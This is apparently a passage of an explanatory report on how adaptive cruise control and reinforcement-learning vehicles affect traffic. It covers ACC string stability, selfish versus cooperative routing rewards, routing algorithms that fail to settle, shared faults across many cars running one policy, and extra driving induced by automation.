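Later tests produced mostly similar results. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025) reviews theory, simulations and road tests. In Sweden, five ACC cars from four manufacturers took between 1.7 and 2.5 seconds to react. Ten ACC cars on a Hungarian proving ground also amplified disturbances. When seven cars drove almost 500 km together on public roads, lines of more than three or four became too unstable to be safe. Longer time gaps generally improved stability.

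Earlier simulations were much more optimistic. One predicted that congestion could almost disappear if 20% of cars had suitable ACC. Korbmacher and colleagues explain that commercial systems react slowly because manufacturers prioritize passenger comfort.

Newer systems can also keep speeding up and slowing down behind a car that holds a constant speed. Donà, Mattas and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Issues in Adaptive Cruise Control System and Traffic Implication*, drove three cars with advanced driver assistance about 3,000 km on German motorways. One of the cars did this, with its speed swinging about 0.9 m/s above and below the average every 27 seconds.

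Removing the swing would have saved that car only about 1% of its fuel. Donà and colleagues then simulated ACC cars behind a leader with the same swing. In a line of five cars, typical acceleration rose by 50%, and in a line of 20 it more than doubled, while flow fell by 1.5%. They note that real cars may not respond to very small speed changes, so the simulation may exaggerate the effect. On the road, however, a car behind the oscillating one did enlarge the swing.

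### What this means for RL vehicles with stock ACC

Some policies, like the one used on Interstate 24, set only the ACC's speed and gap. If such a policy sets a speed above that of the car ahead (the leader), the ACC controls how the RL vehicle follows the leader, and any instability in the ACC affects how the RL vehicle drives. The policy can avoid this by setting a speed slightly below the leader's, so that the RL vehicle cruises steadily while the gap opens.

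In Gunter and colleagues' simulations, disturbances grew faster at the shortest gap setting for almost every car. A policy that selects this setting to save road space may therefore strengthen the waves it is supposed to damp. Engineers can prevent this only if the training simulator reproduces the slow response of the real ACC, because short gaps would look harmless with a simulated ACC that reacts instantly.

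Where engineers control acceleration directly, they can make stability a training requirement by penalising any policy that fails the stability condition. They also need to simulate hard braking with a long line of followers, because the stability condition does not cover that case.

Stock systems need a different remedy. *Experimental investigation of the multianticipation mechanism* discusses cars that respond to several vehicles ahead and so could get earlier warning without radio links. Donà and colleagues call for rules that cover driver assistance as well as full automation. A United Nations working group was then developing such rules, but a rule on lane keeping or driver attention would not by itself make cars string stable.

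### When each car minimises its own travel time

An automated vehicle that gives its passenger a comfortable ride can make the drivers behind it brake more, and the first reward functions in the Interstate 24 project had a similar flaw. This conflict between what is good for one passenger and what is good for other drivers is easier to measure in route choice, because a car that takes the quickest road adds to the delay of everyone else on it.

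Suppose 1,000 drivers choose between two roads. The long road always takes 20 minutes. The short road takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars on it. If each driver minimises only their own time, all 1,000 end up on the short road, which then also takes 20 minutes. If 500 take each road, the short one takes 15 minutes and the average travel time falls to 17.5 minutes.

In the second case, each car on the short road spends 15 minutes there and delays about 500 others by 0.01 minutes each, or 5 minutes in total. It therefore adds 20 minutes to total travel time, the same as a car on the long road. A driver on the long road who counts the delay to others has no reason to switch, but one who counts only their own time can save 5 minutes by switching.

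Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, put this cost into the reward:

reward = −own travel time − β × delay caused to all other vehicles

A car with β = 0 is selfish. The delay a car causes is calculated by rerunning the simulated day without that car and comparing everyone else's travel times with and without it.

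Psarou and colleagues tested the reward on the road networks of Ingolstadt in Germany, with 1,035 vehicles, and Provins in France, with 523. For the first 300 simulated days, human drivers each chose among four routes. RL vehicles then replaced some of them and trained for 10,000 days, while the remaining humans kept choosing routes with the probabilities they had learned. They then switched off training and measured travel times over 100 days. When the RL vehicles routed selfishly, human drivers took longer than before in both towns at every automated share tested. The table gives the changes in Ingolstadt with 40% of vehicles automated.

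| Automated cars that count the delay to others (β = 0.1) | Human drivers | Automated cars | All vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (selfish) | 1.66% longer | 3.74% shorter | 0.50% shorter |
| All | 1.06% longer | 3.79% shorter | 0.88% shorter |
| The 40% with most influence on traffic | 1.25% longer | 3.78% shorter | 0.76% shorter |
| The 10% with most influence on traffic | 1.50% longer | 3.78% shorter | 0.61% shorter |

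Selfish routing shortened the average trip slightly by saving the automated cars time, but it made human drivers' trips longer. Training with the cooperative reward cut this added time by about a third without slowing the automated cars on average. The improvement for human drivers was several times the spread between training runs, but the improvement across all vehicles was only about as large as that spread.

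Raising the weight on other drivers to β = 0.2 improved human drivers' results by another 0.1 percentage points, but the automated cars lost 1.3, and the overall improvement fell to about 0.4%, slightly below the selfish result. At β = 1, the reward measures exactly how much a car adds to total travel time, so a perfect learner should be able to do at least as well overall as selfish cars. The poor results at higher weights therefore probably come from the learning. Each car's estimated delay is the sum of small changes in the trips of about a thousand other vehicles, and random variation in those trips may hide the effect of the car's own route.

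Owners might resist such a reward because it can lengthen their own trips. When the reward included the delay to others for only the 10% most influential automated cars, those cars' trips took 0.18% longer than before automation, while the selfish automated cars' trips took 4.21% less time. A manufacturer that voluntarily adopted the cooperative reward could leave its customers with slower trips than a competitor's customers. Regulators could require every fleet to use the reward, or charge cars for the delay they cause.

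### Routing policies that never settle

The city results came after long training in a simulator. In *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025) found that learning can also fail altogether on a much smaller network. The network has two routes, a shorter one where cars must give way at a junction and a longer one where they have priority. In the better of its two stable states, all 22 drivers take the shorter route, with an average travel time of 53.1 seconds.

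A single RL vehicle quickly learned to take the same route as everyone else. Psarou and colleagues then replaced 10 drivers with RL vehicles that learned at the same time, each rewarded for keeping its own trip short. They tried seven standard algorithms, including two multi-agent versions of proximal policy optimisation (IPPO and MAPPO), for 8,000 simulated days (about 22 years). The table gives average travel times after training, in seconds.

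| Algorithm | Settled on the best route | Automated cars | Human drivers | All | All, if humans adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | Yes | 57.4 | 51.2 | 54.0 | 72.3 |
| IPPO | Yes | 59.1 | 55.9 | 57.4 | 70.1 |
| QMIX | No | 67.9 | 66.2 | 67.0 | 65.6 |
| VDN | No | 69.1 | 67.1 | 68.0 | 72.2 |
| IQL | No | 68.7 | 67.9 | 68.3 | 65.9 |
| MASAC | No | 69.3 | 70.1 | 69.7 | 70.0 |
| ISAC | No | 72.1 | 71.5 | 71.8 | 68.1 |

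With the five algorithms that did not settle, the average trip took 26% to 35% longer than with only human drivers. Each car was learning while the others kept changing their behaviour, so a route that was good one day could be bad the next. Some algorithms began to fail with as few as four RL vehicles.

The last column comes from runs in which human drivers also changed routes with a probability of 10%. In these runs, even the two successful algorithms failed, because traffic moved to the state in which everyone takes the longer route. No single driver gains by switching back while all the others stay on it.

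The average travel time of all 22 cars is more informative than the difference between automated and human-driven cars. In runs that began with everyone on the longer route, IPPO restored the old average of 65.9 seconds exactly, but the automated cars took 69.9 seconds and the human-driven cars 62.5. Part of that difference must come from which drivers the automated cars replaced.

Psarou and colleagues argue that current simulators don't reproduce human route choice well enough for reliable training, and that learning on real streets would disrupt traffic for years. Developers could avoid that disruption by training in simulation and freezing the policy before release, but they would still have to check how it performs when drivers respond to it. The researchers call for standard test networks, more realistic models of route choice and careful deployment.

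A cooperative reward also helped the cars settle. In *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima*, Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025) tested three algorithms on the same two-route network. With selfish rewards, trips averaged 62 to 66 seconds for automated cars and 64 to 70 for human drivers. When the reward included the delay to all other drivers, the averages fell to 58 to 59 seconds for automated cars and 51 to 52 for humans, and some runs came close to the best state after about 100 days.

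This network is an easy case, however, because the best route for each car is also the best for everyone. In the French town of Saint-Arnoult, where the two differ, Psarou and colleagues replaced 10 of 111 drivers with automated cars and trained them for 300 days. The cooperative reward cut total travel time by about 5 seconds out of 27,494. The automated cars together saved about 7 seconds, nearly all on one car's trip, so the human drivers lost about 2 seconds. These differences are too small to show a benefit.

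The weight β is also hard to choose in advance. Psarou and colleagues used 200 in the two-route network and 0.3 in Saint-Arnoult, but in Ingolstadt even 0.2 was too high. The first two experiments capped how much the delay to any one driver could count, so their weights are not directly comparable with the one for Ingolstadt. Designers would probably have to tune the weight for each city.

### Many copies of one policy

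Human drivers make different mistakes, and many of these cancel out. If 100 drivers independently misjudge the right speed, typically by 1 m/s, their average error is only about 0.1 m/s. But if 100 automated cars run the same policy on the same faulty data, they all make the same error, so an error of 1 m/s does not average out.

Automated cars that follow too far back reduce traffic flow more as their share of traffic grows. In slow traffic at 10 m/s, setting the target speed 1 m/s too low made the simplest wave-damping controller settle 5.6 metres further back than a human driver. If 4% of cars did this, the flow of the simulated Interstate 24 drivers would fall by about 1%, and if half did, by about 13%. A fault that nobody notices in a trial with a few cars could therefore cause queues after wide release.

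A policy can also fail when several cars use it, because together they create traffic conditions that were absent from its training. This probably happened when the Flow-type policy controlled 40% of the cars on the simulated ring. Lyu and colleagues found that clusters of automated cars can strengthen traffic waves.

Rare events can expose a shared weakness in the same way. AAA (2025), the American motoring organisation, tested hands-on and hands-off driver-assistance systems in heavy traffic. A notable event occurred every 3.2 miles on average, and the driver had to intervene in 85% of them. The most common fault, a poor response to a car cutting in, occurred every 8.6 miles. AAA did not test RL vehicles, and these figures do not measure wave damping. But if a widely used policy handled cut-ins badly, every vehicle running it would have the same fault at a busy merge.

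Cars of the same type can also hand control back to their drivers at about the same point in a stop-and-go wave. Gunter and colleagues' car A switched off its ACC below 25 mph, so in a deep wave every driver of that model would have to take over just as the car ahead was braking hardest.

A fault in shared data can also affect many cars at once, as the server fault during the 100-car test showed. A missing feed is easier to handle than a wrong one because the software can detect the loss and switch to the car's own sensors. Stale or false data may look normal, so cars also need to ignore old messages and compare target speeds with the traffic they measure. Tampering with shared software or data could also make many cars fail at once.

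Before release, developers can simulate a policy at many penetration rates, with the automated cars clustered or evenly spaced, and with data feeds that fail or give wrong values. Some failures will still appear only on the road. Releasing the policy to a small share of cars first limits the damage, but it cannot reveal problems that arise only when many copies interact. Developers would therefore have to keep measuring traffic as the share grows, and be able to return cars to an earlier version of the software.

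### More driving

Even cars that drive perfectly can worsen congestion if people use them more. Farah Naz and Stephen Mattingly, civil engineers at the University of Texas at Arlington, combined earlier estimates of how automated vehicles change total distance driven. Their review, published in *Travel Behaviour and Society*, found an average rise of 5.95% across 195 estimates from 26 articles, according to Nordqvist's *Self-driving vehicles could widen access while adding traffic* (2026). *Autonomous Vehicles Could Create More Gridlock* (2026) reports that the estimates concern vehicles that can drive themselves without supervision.

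Shared vehicles such as robotaxis accounted for a smaller rise (about 5.3%) than other automated vehicles (about 6.9%). Researchers quoted in Lopez's *The promise of self-driving cars hits a traffic snag* (2026) say the likely causes are that people may accept longer commutes if they do not have to drive, and that cars may travel empty to fetch a passenger, return home or find parking. Streetsblog USA's *Study* (2026) adds that easier and cheaper rides could draw people away from public transport. It also reports that, according to the review, empty trips could as much as double the distance driven in a city, far more than the average rise.

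A 6% rise in traffic can cause a breakdown on a road that is nearly full. In a lane with a capacity of 1,990 vehicles per hour and a demand of 1,900, 5.95% more traffic raises demand to about 2,013, and the lane breaks down. If the outflow then drops by 10%, to about 1,790, the queue grows by more than 220 vehicles every hour. If 4% of cars kept a one-second gap, capacity would rise to about 2,020, barely enough to carry the extra demand. The extra driving would also cancel most of the 7.5% gain that Kumar and colleagues simulated with RL vehicles only.

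Nordqvist points out that the review's average is a summary of research estimates, not a measured effect of today's robotaxis, and that more distance driven does not mean an equal increase in congestion. Extra trips at night or on empty roads, for example, delay few people. The average is therefore not a forecast for a particular road. It also applies less directly to RL vehicles like those on Interstate 24, which still need a driver and cannot make empty trips.

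Even partial automation may encourage people to drive more. UT Austin's *Do Autonomous Driving Features Really Make Roads Safer?* (2022) describes a study in which owners of cars with features such as automatic braking and lane sensing reported driving further than similar people without them. This comparison cannot show that the features caused the extra driving, because people who drive a lot may be more likely to buy them.

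Better driving policies cannot solve this problem because they affect how a car drives, not whether the trip takes place. Road pricing can affect both. In the two-road example, a toll on the short road worth 5 minutes of a driver's time would make each driver account for the delay they cause others. It would apply to both human-driven and empty cars. Rodier, Jaller and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Vehicles are Expected to Increase Driving and Emissions Without Policy Intervention*, concluded that road pricing could counteract the harmful effects of automated vehicles. Without it, they expected more driving and higher emissions, while congestion could improve or worsen somewhat.
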